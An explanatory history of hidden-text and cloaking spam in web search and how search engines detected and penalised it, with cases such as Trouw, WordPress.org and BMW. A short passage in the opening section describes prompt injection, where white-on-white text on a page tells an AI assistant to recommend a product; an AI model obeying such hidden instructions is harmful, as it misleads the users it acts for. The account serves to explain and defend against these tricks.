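# Hidden-text and cloaking spam in web search, and how search engines countered it

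## What a search engine reads and what a visitor sees

Hidden-text spam and cloaking mislead a search engine about the content of a web page. A site owner using hidden text puts words in the page's code that visitors cannot see on the displayed page, such as white letters on a white background. A site owner using cloaking deceives the search engine by having the server send it a different version of the page from the one human visitors get. Site owners have used both tricks since the mid-1990s to get a higher place in search results than the visible page would earn. Over the following decades, search engines responded with written rules, penalties, and technical checks that came increasingly close to viewing a page as a person does. Since 2023, the tricks have also been used on AI assistants, which are language-model systems that read web pages to answer a user or act for one.

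Search engines still need rules against the old forms. In November 2026, Google's spam policies listed white text on a white background as the first example of hidden text, and their definition of spam had expanded to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search.

### From code to screen

Both tricks depend on the fact that a web page is stored as code, which a browser turns into what the visitor sees. A server, the computer that holds a website, keeps each page as a set of files. The HTML file contains the words, with tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links. Stylesheets, written in a language called CSS, set colours, sizes and positions. Scripts are small programs, usually in JavaScript, that can alter the page after it arrives, and on some sites they supply nearly all of the text. A browser asks the server for the page, receives the files in small packets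 and assembles them. *How the web works*, a beginner's guide on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes this exchange in more detail.

Rendering a page means applying its styles and scripts to work out what appears on the screen. MDN's *Populating the page* divides rendering into five steps. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements, then turns the stylesheets into a tree of style rules. It merges the two into a render tree, calculates the size and position of every box in that tree, and paints the boxes as pixels.

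Different tricks hide text at different stages of this process. Text styled with "display: none" never enters the render tree and takes up no room. Text styled with "visibility: hidden" stays in the render tree and leaves a blank space on the page. The browser lays out and paints white text on a white background like any other text, but visitors can't distinguish it from the background. In all three cases, the words are in the tree of elements from the first step, so a program that stops there can read all of them.

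### From crawler to index

A search engine answers queries from copies of web pages collected beforehand, not from the live web. Its crawler, a program that downloads web pages for a search engine or an AI system, collects these copies. Google's crawler, Googlebot, finds new addresses by following links from known pages and reading the lists of pages that site owners submit, according to Google's guide to how search works. Googlebot then requests each page from the server much as a browser would.

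A simple crawler saves a page's HTML and moves on to the next address, but Googlebot now also runs the page's scripts. According to Google's guide for web developers, *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics*, a page that loads without an error joins a queue for rendering, unless its owner has asked to keep it out of search results. It may wait there for a few seconds or considerably longer. A version of Chrome that works without a display then runs the scripts, and Google indexes the resulting HTML. Google also warns in the guide that not all bots can run JavaScript, so a page that Googlebot can read in full may look almost empty to another crawler.

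The index is the search engine's stored record of pages and their words. For each page, Google analyses the text, the title, the descriptions attached to images, and the images and videos themselves. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It also records details such as the page's language and the country it serves. When someone enters a query, Google searches the index and orders the matches by what it says are hundreds of factors.

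A search engine ranks a page using a record it made earlier from a copy that the site's server sent. A site owner can cheat by adding content that the page doesn't display, or by having the server send the search engine a different copy from the one visitors get.

### What a server can tell about its visitors

To serve different copies of a page to crawlers and people, a server has to tell them apart. It can check the sender's IP address, which every request carries so that the server knows where to reply. It can also check the user agent, a string that requests normally include to identify the browser or crawler. MDN's *User-Agent* lists a string for Firefox on Windows that contains "Windows NT 6.1" and "Firefox/47.0", and one for Google's crawler that contains "Googlebot/2.1".

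A browser's request often also includes the address of the page whose link the visitor clicked, in a header with the misspelt name "Referer". MDN's *Referer header* lists legitimate uses for it, such as analytics and logging, but a server can also use it to tell that a visitor has just come from a page of search results.

Any program can send any user-agent string, so an IP address is better evidence of who is making a request. Google says its crawlers identify themselves by both, along with the domain name registered for the address, and it publishes a test for site owners who suspect that a spammer is posing as Googlebot. The site owner looks up the domain name for the IP address, checks that the domain is one of Google's, then looks up that name and confirms that it leads back to the same address. For large numbers of requests, the site owner can instead check the addresses against Google's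 published lists of IP ranges. These checks work equally well for a cloaker who wants to be sure that a visitor is the real Googlebot.

AI assistants are no harder to identify, at least when they give their names. When ChatGPT visits a web page to answer a user's question, the request may carry the name ChatGPT-User, and ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, publishes the IP addresses that go with that name. The *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, lists similar names, including Claude-User for Anthropic's assistant and Perplexity-User for Perplexity's.

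### One shop page, four readers

Suppose a small shop sells walking boots and would like to attract people who search for running shoes, which it does not stock. The owner adds a line to the page, so that the code reads:

```html
<body style="background: white">
  <h1>Walking boots</h1>
  <p>Hand-stitched leather, £140 a pair.</p>
  <p style="color: white">running shoes cheap trainers marathon shoes sale</p>
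</body>
```

A visitor sees a heading, a description and a price above a blank white strip. Nothing suggests that the strip contains text, although dragging the cursor across it would highlight the hidden words.

A crawler that reads only the code collects all three lines. The index then lists the shop's page under "running shoes" and "marathon", and a search for either may return it. The search engine could scan the code for white text, which would work on this page because the colour is set right next to the words. But in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey of search spam, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina pointed out that the colour can also be set in an attached stylesheet. A crawler that never downloads the stylesheet cannot find the colour.

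A crawler that renders pages does download the stylesheet. It can work out that the last line is white, where the line appears on the page, and that the background there is also white. A detector needs both the words and this information about their appearance. But the words are still in the rendered HTML, which Google indexes, so the search engine's engineers have to write a further rule that compares text with its background and sets the penalty for a match.

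The AI assistant in this example reads the page without a browser. A tool fetches the page, extracts the text and passes it to the language model, which receives something like "Walking boots. Hand-stitched leather, £140 a pair. running shoes cheap trainers marathon shoes sale." The extracted text doesn't include the colour, which was the main sign that the last few words were not meant for customers. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes how text in the background colour of a web page or PDF file is invisible to a reader but remains when a program exports the document as text. An extractor could leave out such text only if it worked out the styles first.

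Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from June 2026, describes a working tool of roughly this kind, which retrieves the full text of a page for the company's Claude models. The tool does not support sites that rely on JavaScript to produce their content, so in that respect it is closer to the code-only crawler than to Googlebot. Other assistants do operate a browser, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds as web agents. Even with a browser, how much the model can tell about a page's appearance depends largely on whether the builders give it plain text or markup that keeps the tags. Markup would at least keep the word "white" beside the shop's last line.

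### Two gaps, two checks

All four readers of the boot page received identical code, and the difference was between what that code contains and what a screen displays. With cloaking, the server sends different code to different readers. Suppose the owner deletes the white line and sets up the server to check where each request comes from. If a request comes from one of Googlebot's addresses, the server sends a page about running shoes, in ordinary black type. It sends everyone else the boot page. Google's own example is more extreme, with a page about travel destinations for the search engine and a page about discount drugs for the user.

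A check for hidden text takes one copy of a page and compares its text with how it looks when displayed. Murray's tool makes an image of the part of the page where a suspicious passage should be, runs character recognition on the image, and reports any words in the code that are missing from the image. The cloaked page would pass because every word in the crawler's copy is visible, and the copy accurately depicts a running-shoe shop. Customers get a different page, which the check never receives.

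A cloaking check requests the page twice, once identifying itself as the crawler and once as a browser, and compares the two copies. The original boot page would pass despite its white line, because the server sends the same file both times.

A search engine can run the two checks separately, or combine them by having its crawler pose as a regular browser and render the page it receives. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested this disguise in 2005. Changing the user agent does not change the crawler's IP address, however, and they also reported that some spammers kept lists of the addresses that search engines used. Even a crawler at an unfamiliar address may miss the deception if the server practises referrer cloaking, showing the real destination only to visitors who arrive from a search results page.

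A mismatch also does not prove deceit, because plenty of honest pages hide text. Google exempts tabs and accordions that open on a click, slideshows, tooltips, and text meant to help people who use screen readers. It does not treat a paywall as cloaking if Googlebot can see everything that a subscriber can and the publisher follows Google's guidance. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mentioned sites that sent crawlers a copy without advertisements and navigation links, and thought some search engines might welcome this. Google's definitions depend on purpose. Hidden text is an offence when it is there "solely to manipulate search engines", and cloaking requires an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Software can measure a difference between two texts fairly easily, but it can only infer intent from evidence such as what the extra words are about.

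### Boosting and hiding

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina organised their survey around the distinction between boosting techniques, which raise a page's ranking, and hiding techniques, which conceal the boosting from visitors and from the editors whom search engines employ to look for spam. White type and a second copy are hiding techniques, and they don't raise a page's ranking by themselves. On the shop's page, the words "running shoes" boost the ranking and the white colour hides them. If the owner printed the line in black, a crawler that reads only the code would index the same words, but customers would see gibberish and a reviewer could spot it at a glance.

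Boosting includes more than stray keywords. Some spammers dumped entire dictionaries into a page so that it would match rare queries, and others built networks of sites solely to link to one another. The two researchers classed hidden text, cloaking and redirection as hiding. In redirection, a page sends the browser elsewhere as soon as it loads, so the search engine indexes a page that visitors never read. They estimated that 10 to 15% of the content on the web was spam. This is a rough estimate based on three samples from 2002 and 2003, in which reviewers judged 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites to be spam. The survey has no separate figures for hidden text or cloaking.

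A search engine can counter either the repeated words or their concealment. If its ranking gives no credit for repeated words, spammers gain nothing by hiding them and the search engine doesn't need to find them. If repeated words still raise a page's ranking, the search engine has to detect the concealment and deal with the difficulties of judging intent.

A site owner can use the same hiding technique to influence an AI assistant, but with different words. A list of shoe keywords would probably have little effect on a language model summarising the shop's page, but a sentence in the same white type telling the assistant to recommend these boots above all others might have more. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. It can work because many such systems combine their developers' instructions with outside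 material in a single natural-language prompt and, as Khodayari and colleagues explain, have no reliable way to separate the two.

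## Invisible keywords and the first cloaked pages, 1995 to 2001

In the 1990s a site owner could often raise a page in search results by adding words to it, whether or not anyone could see them. Search engines ranked pages mainly by where a search term appeared and how often. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the website Search Engine Watch, called this the location/frequency method. The site's *How Search Engines Rank Web Pages*, as it appeared online in October 2000, explains that a word counted for more in the title or the first few paragraphs. Pages also tended to rank higher if the word made up a larger share of their text. Every major engine followed the method to some degree and added its own rules.

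A high ranking was worth money because many searchers wanted to buy something. The textbook passage *Spam* gives the example of someone searching for "maui golf real estate", who probably wants to buy property. Estate agents had good reason to repeat those four words as long as search engines counted the repetitions.

### How repetition raised a score

Engines measured frequency with variants of a formula known as TF-IDF. TF, or term frequency, is the number of times a word appears in a text divided by the number of words in the text. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is across the engine's whole collection. In the simple version that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use, it is the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. The score of a page p for a query q is then

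```
TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)
```

where the sum runs over every term t that appears in both the page and the query.

Their example is a 30-word page that contains "apple" six times, in a collection where 4 of the 40 documents contain the word. TF is 6/30, or 0.2, and IDF is 40/4, or 10, so the page scores 2.0 for the query "apple". If the owner adds "apple" 20 more times in white type, the page has 50 words, 26 of them "apple", and TF rises to 0.52. IDF stays at 10 because the page already contained the word. The score rises to 5.2, while a visitor still sees the same 30 words.

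Each further repetition adds less to the score. With 100 hidden repetitions instead of 20, the score is about 8.2, and it can never pass 10, because TF cannot exceed 1. Repetition also lowers the TF of the page's other words. If "pie" made up three of the original 30 words, its TF falls from 0.1 to 0.06 when "apple" is added 20 times. A spammer who wanted the page to appear for many queries did better to add many different words.

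HTML itself let site owners add words that visitors would not see, through the keywords meta tag, a list in the page's header that browsers do not display. AltaVista, one of the big engines of the period, treated words in this tag like ordinary page text, according to Search Engine Watch. HotBot and Infoseek gave pages a slight boost for them, and Lycos did not read them. Spammers abused the tag so heavily that by 2005, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report, engines gave it low priority or ignored it. Engines could not treat hidden text the same way, because that would have meant ignoring the body of the page.

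### Ways of hiding the words

In Search Engine Watch's *Search Engine Spamming Articles*, Sullivan claims to have coined the term "search engine spamming" in early 1996. The page also lists "spammage" and "spamdexing", a blend of "spamming" and "indexing", as other names for the same methods. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina still gave "spamdexing" as a synonym in 2005.

The simplest way to hide a block of keywords was to make the text the same colour as the background, as the boot shop did. Crawlers recorded it as ordinary body text. By the end of 2000, guides to website promotion were warning owners against the practice.

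Tiny text worked in much the same way. Site owners set words in a font too small to read, sometimes in the background colour as well, and the crawler gave them the same weight as normal-sized text. Engines could check the size in the font tag, but a strict limit would also have caught some honest sites that used small type in their design.

Spammers hid links as well as words. To make a one-pixel link, they attached the link to an image one pixel wide and one pixel high, either transparent or in the background colour, and left out the usual clickable text. The crawler recorded a link with no words attached. This did not improve the linking page's TF-IDF score, but it could help the linked page on engines that counted links.

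Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also describe scripts that hid part of a page. The words were in the HTML, but the script stopped the visitor's browser from displaying them. Crawlers at the time did not run scripts, so they recorded the words anyway. A check on colour or font size would not have detected the hidden text.

Two other tricks, moving text off the edge of the screen and covering it with an image, probably became common later, because they rely on stylesheets to control exact positions. The 2005 survey mentions neither. *Search Engine Land Hiding Text & Spamming Search Engines, Said Sullivan* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2007) describes a case of off-screen text. Sullivan's new site had a stylesheet that indented some text by minus 9,000 pixels, and Sullivan learned of it only when someone pointed out a forum thread about it. A crawler reading only the HTML would have recorded both off-screen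 text and text behind an image as normal.

### What the engines did about it

Search engines could measure repetition more easily than invisibility. In 1997 Ariadne, a web magazine for information professionals, reported that some engines had begun to ignore keywords that appeared more than six or seven times in a row, and that Lycos was starting to demote pages with long strings of repeated words. It also explained how page owners got round this: someone who wanted "London" and "hotels" three times each could alternate them so that neither word followed itself.

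Many site owners believed that engines allowed a word at most seven times in the meta tags, a myth that Sullivan traced to Infoseek's old help files. In October 1997, Infoseek's product manager, Sue LaChance Porter, told Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Update* (1997) that there was no fixed number and that "at some point we'd just stop counting". Spammers could not write pages to fit a limit they didn't know, but honest owners had to guess at it too.

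Infoseek had already spent the summer tightening its spam filters. According to Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Report* (1997), it had also stopped accepting pages from GeoCities, a host of free home pages, where a spammer whose address a search engine had banned could open another account. The restriction covered only Infoseek's web submission form, so GeoCities members could still submit pages by email, but it applied to all of them. The tighter filters also led people whom Sullivan called "spam vigilantes" to resubmit other people's pages in the hope that Infoseek would penalise them.

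Search Engine Watch's guide to AltaVista, which covers roughly 2001 to 2003, lists "invisible text or text too small to read" first among the practices AltaVista considered spam. AltaVista's software automatically excluded pages with excessive repetition and near-identical copies when it detected them. Other suspicious pages went onto a report for a person to review, and AltaVista could remove an entire site and block further submissions from it. The guide doesn't include invisible text among the automatic exclusions, so AltaVista may have left it largely to the reviewers. AltaVista also might not list a page written mostly in font size 2 or below. Its practice in the 1990s may have been different.

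### Cloaking enters the trade

Checks for invisible or tiny text did not work on cloaked pages, because the copy sent to the crawler did not need to hide any words.

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the word "cloaking" to at least 1999 in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of raising clients' sites in search results. The paper explains that the text that ranked best was often very different from the page a client wanted customers to see. Cloaking let an SEO firm show the first to search engines and the second to customers. The firm could also write a separate page for each engine's ranking method, and competitors could not copy this work by opening the public page.

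Some site owners had a more innocent reason to cloak. Excite's crawler could not read frames, which divide a browser window among several documents, so a site built with them might have to cloak to get into Excite at all. This came up at a conference in August 2000, where representatives of AltaVista, Excite and Inktomi, along with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, took questions about cloaking. grnidone (2000) reports in *From the Search Engine Strategies Conference* that one panellist said "the tactic is not the issue, intent is", and the others agreed. Cloaking might prompt a check and delay a listing, but a site would be kept out only if the crawler's copy was about something completely different from what visitors saw. The account is second-hand, from an optimiser whose boss had attended, and it may make the engines sound more relaxed than they were.

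Optimisation was big business by 2000, when the advertising network 24/7 Media bought the optimisation company Website Results for shares worth close to $95 million. InternetNews' *24/7 Media Acquires Search Engine Optimizer* lists eBay and E*TRADE among the company's clients. In an article about the sale that September, quoted by Wang and colleagues, Sullivan said of cloaking that "every major performance-based SEO firm I know of does". This was Sullivan's impression of the firms that charged by results, and the article gave no count.

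Searchers did have one way to catch a cloaker. Google offered a cached copy of each page it had indexed, which showed what its crawler had received. A cloaker could prevent Google from offering the copy by adding a tag to the page.

### The argument over good and bad cloaking

In October 2000 Mikkel Svendsen, the product manager of a large Scandinavian search engine, posted *Comment on cloaking from a SE* on WebmasterWorld, a forum where many optimisers met. Svendsen (2000) told them they could send crawlers specially written pages, which Svendsen preferred to call "personalized delivery", as long as the pages targeted only relevant searches. Anyone who used the technique to manipulate the index risked a ban or a very low ranking. Svendsen thought cloaking would be easy to detect, but that it would be hard to tell good cloaking from bad. The rough plan was to list all the sites that cloaked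 and check small samples of their pages, by hand or with software.

An optimiser replying to Svendsen defined good cloaking as cloaking that protects the code while giving the crawler and the visitor "substantially" the same content. Some optimisers worried about theft, and one wrote that a competitor had copied their code in 1997 and that they now cloaked only to stop it happening again.

Alan Perkins, a search engine marketer, opposed all cloaking. He defined spam as anything done purely to manipulate a ranking artificially, and argued that the links optimisers put on cloaked pages were spam because visitors never saw them, so they could only affect rankings. A forum moderator called Air replied that the same links were on the visible page, and that including them on the cloaked copy gave the linked sites proper credit with the search engines. Air also argued that a cloaked page was not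 disguised, because it went through the same spam filters and ranking as any other page.

Air's first point is a fair answer when the two pages match. The second does not account for the harm to the searcher, who clicks on the result and gets a page that the filters never examined.

In the same debate, Perkins accepted that a server could send different versions of a page to phones, televisions and search engines, provided that any user could ask to see any version. Perkins objected to versions that only a crawler could get. According to Wu and Davison's summary in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Perkins argued in a 2001 paper that all agent-based cloaking is spam, whatever the content, because its purpose is to manipulate rankings.

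Sullivan disagreed. ClickZ's *Ending the Cloaking Debate, Part 2* (2003) argues that cloaking is not automatically spam, although spam is often cloaked. Among the search engines, Google considered cloaking spam, Inktomi and Teoma had guidelines against it, and Sullivan knew of no written rule at FAST or AltaVista. ClickZ's *Ending the Cloaking Debate, Part 1* adds that some engines with such guidelines arguably still allowed cloaking or practised it.

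AltaVista went further and sold a service that, as Search Engine Watch observed, essentially allowed cloaking. Under its Trusted Feed programme, businesses submitted 500 or more pages and paid 15 to 60 cents per click. They could supply their own titles, keywords and descriptions in place of what the crawler would normally have gathered. AltaVista compared the feed with the real pages and made periodic spot checks, and it could impose a spam penalty if the feed and the pages differed significantly in meaning.

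Perkins's position has the practical advantage that an engine can apply it without judging a site's intent. If a server needs to recognise the crawler to decide what to send, the site is probably cloaking. But a strict ban would also catch a site that cloaked only because Excite could not read frames. AltaVista's test more directly addressed the harm to searchers, though it took much more work because a person or program had to compare what the two versions meant.

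### Why links helped only partly

While this argument went on, engines were giving more weight to evidence that an owner could not create by editing a single page. In August 1997, Search Engine Watch reported that several engines already used link popularity, either to move pages up the results or to decide which pages to list. A month earlier, Robin Li had launched Hyperlink, a demonstration engine with information from over 5 million pages. It indexed only the text of links and credited those words to the page each link pointed to, so hidden keywords on a page did nothing for that page's own ranking. However, a page with a million links reading "Netscape" could still do badly in a search for "browser".

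Most engines began to consider links but kept using word counts. Excite gave well-linked pages only a slight boost in 2000. Google's PageRank went further by scoring a page on both the number and the importance of the pages linking to it.

A page's link score can outweigh hidden text, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an engine multiplies a page's TF-IDF score by a score for its links. The page with 20 hidden copies of "apple" gets 5.2 for its words and 1 for its links, for a total of 5.2. A page without hidden text that gets the original 2.0 for its words and 3 for its links totals 6.0 and ranks higher. If the two pages had equal link scores, the page with hidden words would still rank higher.

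Hidden words remained useful for rare queries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that such a query may have only a couple of relevant pages, so even a spam page with few links could rank near the top.

Spammers also began hiding links. In a honey pot scheme, a spammer published something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, and other people linked to it. Hidden links on those pages then passed some of the resulting importance to the page the spammer wanted to promote. Spam sites could reach a high PageRank by collecting links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite a study of sites in AltaVista's index in August 2003, grouped by PageRank. The top group held 86 sites and the next held 665, and almost 20% of the sites sampled from that second group were spam. This percentage is rough because the study sampled at most 50 sites from each group.

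## Written rules, penalties and stylesheet checks, 2002 to 2009

Link scores reduced the value of hidden words but didn't eliminate it, so search engines also tried to make using them risky. In July 2002 one site owner wrote that hidden text had worked for about six months, until Google deleted the pages and their domains from its index. The same trick still worked on some other engines. Over the next few years Google made its ban a public policy and gave offenders a way to return to the results.

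### The rules in writing

Google set out its rules in its webmaster guidelines, a page of advice for site owners. Matt Cutts, an engineer on Google's webspam team, blogged about how the team applied them. In *Recent reinclusions* (2006), he reminded readers that the quality guidelines had been available in many languages for several years.

Google's guidelines combined general principles with short, specific bans. In the version that Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted in February 2006, Google told site owners to make pages for users and not to "present different content to search engines than you display to users". One specific ban covered hidden text and hidden links. Google warned that it might remove an offending site from its index entirely, which would also remove it from the results of Google's partner sites.

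A reader of Cutts's blog asked why Google didn't just give examples of forbidden tricks. In *Communication in other languages* (2006), Cutts compared the guidelines to Peano's axioms, a few rules from which a lot of mathematics follows. Site owners were supposed to work out the details from the principles, but Cutts was "gradually coming around" to giving more examples.

In June 2007, after someone at a conference asked for more detail, Google linked its specific webmaster guidelines to longer explanations of how to spot and fix a problem. Fox (2007), announcing the change for Google in *More details about our webmaster guidelines*, said the rules themselves had not changed. They covered hidden text and links, cloaking and "sneaky redirects", irrelevant keywords, and doorway pages, which site owners create only for search engines. By 2013, the help page on hidden text covered the familiar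 methods, along with a font size of zero and a link attached to a single hyphen.

Yahoo, which had bought the search company Inktomi in 2003, also had written guidelines for content. Hicks (2005), in *WordPress Under Fire for Search-Engine Spamming*, reported that a Yahoo spokesman cited them in March 2005 when the company removed pages belonging to WordPress.org. Najork (2009), at Microsoft, classed both cloaking and stuffing pages with popular search terms as spam in *Web Spam Detection*, and wrote that most commercial engines tried to combat it. O'Reilly's *Avoiding SEO Pitfalls*, a chapter of a handbook on search optimisation, advised site owners to treat Google's list as if it applied to every major engine.

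### Why the rules turned on intent

Google could not ban all hidden text, because honest sites used it too. In the comments on Cutts's *SEO Mistakes*, some site owners brought up drop-down menus, and some brought up email addresses containing invisible decoy words to fool programs that harvest addresses for junk mail. Others built sites in Flash, an animation format that crawlers read poorly, and also supplied a text version. Cutts told one of them not to worry about it.

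The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* was a harder case. In October 2006 its front page contained more than 60 keywords that visitors could not see. Shortened, the HTML and the stylesheet looked like this:

```html
<div class="indexKeywords">nieuws, religie, filosofie, natuur, ...</div>
```

```css
.indexKeywords, .indexLinks, .copyright, .nostylesheetText {
  display: none;
  visibility: hidden;
}
```

The same style rule hid four kinds of text, so software that checks only the style properties cannot tell them apart. One has the class name "nostylesheetText", which sounds like a message for people whose browsers could not load the stylesheet, and that would be an honest use. Another is a list of 60 unconnected nouns named "indexKeywords". The name is better evidence of the list's purpose than the style properties are, and so are the contents, because readers have no use for such a list.

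Cutts justified penalising hidden text on the grounds that users hated it and that it was unfair to sites that competed for the same searches without it. A reader objected that users could hardly mind text they never saw, and that the complaints came from competing site owners. That objection seems right for *Trouw*. Most of the hidden words described subjects the newspaper covered, so someone who found it by searching for "filosofie" was not badly misled. The fairness argument still holds, because a rival newspaper that followed the rules needed visible text to match each of those words.

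### From detection to reinstatement

A case began when software flagged a page or when someone filled in Google's spam report form. A report did not guarantee action. One of Cutts's readers had reported about five sites for hidden text over four years and believed that Google had removed none of them. Cutts did not explain how Google found the keywords on *Trouw*'s site. A Dutch blogger guessed that software had detected them across more than 250,000 pages and that a person had then decided to ban the site.

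A reviewer could check a suspicious page by viewing it with its stylesheet on and then off. In *SEO Advice* (2006), Cutts published both views of thepeoplescube.com, a site whose removal had prompted speculation about political motives. The page looked normal with styles on. Cutts wrote that the site's politics were irrelevant and that Google had acted because of the hidden text.

The reviewer could then place a manual action, a penalty imposed by a person, on a page or a whole site. Najork lists a search engine's options: rank the content lower, remove it from the index, stop crawling it, or treat content connected with it as suspect. For hidden text, Google often chose temporary removal from its results. *Trouw* was removed for at least 30 days.

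Google tried to warn the newspaper *Trouw* by email, in Dutch, quoting the hidden words and naming the page they were on. It sent the message to standard addresses such as "webmaster" and "support", which did not exist at *Trouw*. The newspaper published an article complaining that nobody had warned it. Cutts first replied that Google had sent an email, then conceded in an update that *Trouw* could not have received it. Site owners could also confirm a penalty through Google's online console for webmasters, if they knew to look there. Cutts did not think Google was obliged to notify every site it removed.

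To get a site back into Google, the owner had to delete the offending text and send a reinclusion request, later called a reconsideration request. Google might want to know who had created the spam and how the owner would keep it from returning. *Trouw* removed its hidden words and links, and Google restored the site. Cutts explained that if a site instead ranked badly because of an automatic score, the owner could fix the page and the score would update by itself the next time Google computed it.

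### Hidden links on WordPress.org

WordPress.org distributed free blogging software, and thousands of blogs that used it linked back to the site. Its home page had a PageRank of 8 out of 10 on Google's public scale. In early 2005 the project's leader, Matt Mullenweg, began charging another company a flat fee to host its articles. The articles were surrounded by advertisements and covered subjects such as insurance, mortgages and mesothelioma, a cancer that attracted lawyers' advertising. Search Engine Watch's *WordPress Caught Spamming After Enlisting To Fight Spam* reported that the top advertising position for "mesothelioma" then cost $52.08 per click on one network.

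Links to the articles were at the bottom of the home page, where a style rule indented them by minus 9,000 pixels and hid anything outside the box. This kept the links out of sight in modern browsers, but crawlers still found them, and the articles gained from the home page's high rank. Hicks saw two of the articles ranked 26th and 29th in a Yahoo search for "pet insurance" before Yahoo removed them.

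The blogger Andy Baio exposed the arrangement on Wednesday 30 March 2005. Baio reported almost 120,000 articles, in a passage quoted by Burningbird, while Search Engine Watch reported nearly 200,000. Google began removing them that evening and Yahoo followed on Thursday, but MSN, Microsoft's search engine, was still listing them that afternoon.

Google also appears to have penalised the home page. Its public PageRank score disappeared, and it no longer came up in a search for "WordPress". Other pages, such as the "About" page, kept their scores, so the penalty did not cover the whole site. padawan.info's *Matt Mullenweg draws wordpress.org in muddy waters* (2005) records that Google restored the home page's PageRank after the clean-up but gives no date, so the length of the penalty is uncertain. Search Engine Watch expected it to be short, citing the precedent of WhenU, a software company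 that Google banned for cloaking in 2004 and readmitted after 42 days.

Some WordPress users argued that the money supported a good cause and that nobody had been hurt. Search Engine Watch replied that the guidelines had no exception for good causes. A site broke the rules if its owner intended to show crawlers something that visitors would not see, whatever the money was for. Mullenweg later accepted that the links were wrong and admitted adding them himself, but never explained why they were hidden. Two months before the story broke, WordPress had joined the search engines' campaign against spam links in blog comments.

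### BMW's German site

On 4 February 2006, Cutts announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google had removed bmw.de from its index. *Google Puts the Brakes On BMW's Ranking* (Bailor, 2006) described the site's doorway pages, which were full of text that repeated words such as "Neuwagen", German for "new car". A script on each doorway page immediately sent the visitor's browser to a different page. Google's crawler read the text but did not follow the script, so BMW's server did not need to distinguish the crawler from a browser.

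Cutts cited the rule against showing search engines different content from what users see. Google removed the whole domain because, as Cutts later explained, the doorway pages were at its top level and there was no single section to remove. BMW.com stayed in the index.

BMW took down the pages and sent a reinclusion request. Just Auto reported that bmw.de was back by Wednesday 8 February, four days after the announcement. Ricoh's German site, which Google had penalised for similar pages, also returned.

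Many of the site owners commenting on Cutts's blog were furious. One had been waiting five months for an explanation of a ban, and several thought 30 days was the standard minimum penalty. Google had removed another car maker for 30 days for hidden text on its European site, but Cutts arranged its return after 28. He replied to the commenters that not all penalties lasted 30 days, and that Google had to balance removing spam against keeping sites that many people searched for by name.

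That second point explains the short penalty better than favouritism does, but it also means that much of the complaint is fair. Google makes its own results worse if a search for "BMW" fails to find BMW, but loses almost nothing by leaving out an obscure shop for months. On the other hand, BMW's penalty made international news, which an obscure shop's would not. BMW also may not have kept the rankings it had gained from the doorway pages. Webcertain's *Matt Cutts*, a post on a search marketing company's blog, observed that after the site returned, it ranked entirely differently for words such as "Neuwagen" and "Gebrauchtwagen" (used car).

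### Finding hidden text in the code

Human reviewers could look at only a tiny part of the web. Software could easily detect a font tag that gave text the same colour as its background. By 2002, according to a guide to website promotion, search engines had long been able to detect this, and stylesheets were now the way to hide text. In *SelectORacle*, a message to a programmers' mailing list in November 2003, Willison (2003) gave this use of stylesheets as the reason search crawlers needed software to interpret them.

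Less than three weeks later, on 4 December 2003, Google applied for a patent on doing so. Fritz Schneider and Cutts invented the method described in Google's *Systems and methods for detecting hidden text and hidden links* (2013), a continuation of that application. The software identifies each element of a page, such as a heading, paragraph or image, and builds a tree that records how the elements fit together. It then uses each element's position, colour and other properties to decide whether a visitor could see it.

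A program that compares text only with the page's background colour would wrongly report some readable text as hidden, such as white text in a navy menu on a white page. The program can avoid this error by using the document tree to find the nearest enclosing element with its own background, which in this case is the navy menu.

The program also has to catch text that is nearly the same colour as its background. Stylesheets can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so white is (255, 255, 255). If a spammer puts text coloured (254, 254, 254) on a white background, no visitor can read it, but a test for identical colours misses it. The program can instead add up the three differences, which gives 3 out of a possible 765 here, and it could flag any total below 30, for instance. Pale grey small print at (230, 230, 230) would score 75 and pass. A higher limit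 would catch more spam, but it would also flag more pages that are just badly designed.

Text size needs a separate test. In an example from the patent, a site owner redefines second-level headings so that their text is about one pixel high. The visitor sees at most a thin line, but a search engine that relies on the heading tag may treat the words as especially important. The program can also compare an element's position with the visible area, which would detect the links on WordPress.org. It can check the order of overlapping layers to find text underneath an image. To detect *Trouw*'s keywords, it would only need to read the two properties in the stylesheet.

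A patent does not prove that Google used the method. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Search Algorithm Is Not Dictated By Their Patents* (2013) made this point about the hidden-text patent, while noting that Google had been penalising hidden text for years. Many site owners complained to Cutts about rivals who used hidden text without being penalised, which suggests that Google's detection in 2006 missed a good deal.

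### Where the checks failed

Background images defeated a simple comparison of colours. A page's code gives the image's file name but not its colours, so the program has to download the image and work out which part lies behind the text. A spammer could put black text on a black image and leave the declared background white, and the comparison would miss it. It could also wrongly flag an honest designer who put white text on a dark photograph without changing the white background.

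The crawler also had to obtain the stylesheet. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list addresses that crawlers should not visit, and in 2003 optimisers were already discussing what would happen if a spammer listed the stylesheet there. Some thought that checking the styles of every page on the web would take too much time and bandwidth. That was probably too pessimistic, since many pages on a site usually share one stylesheet and the crawler can keep a copy.

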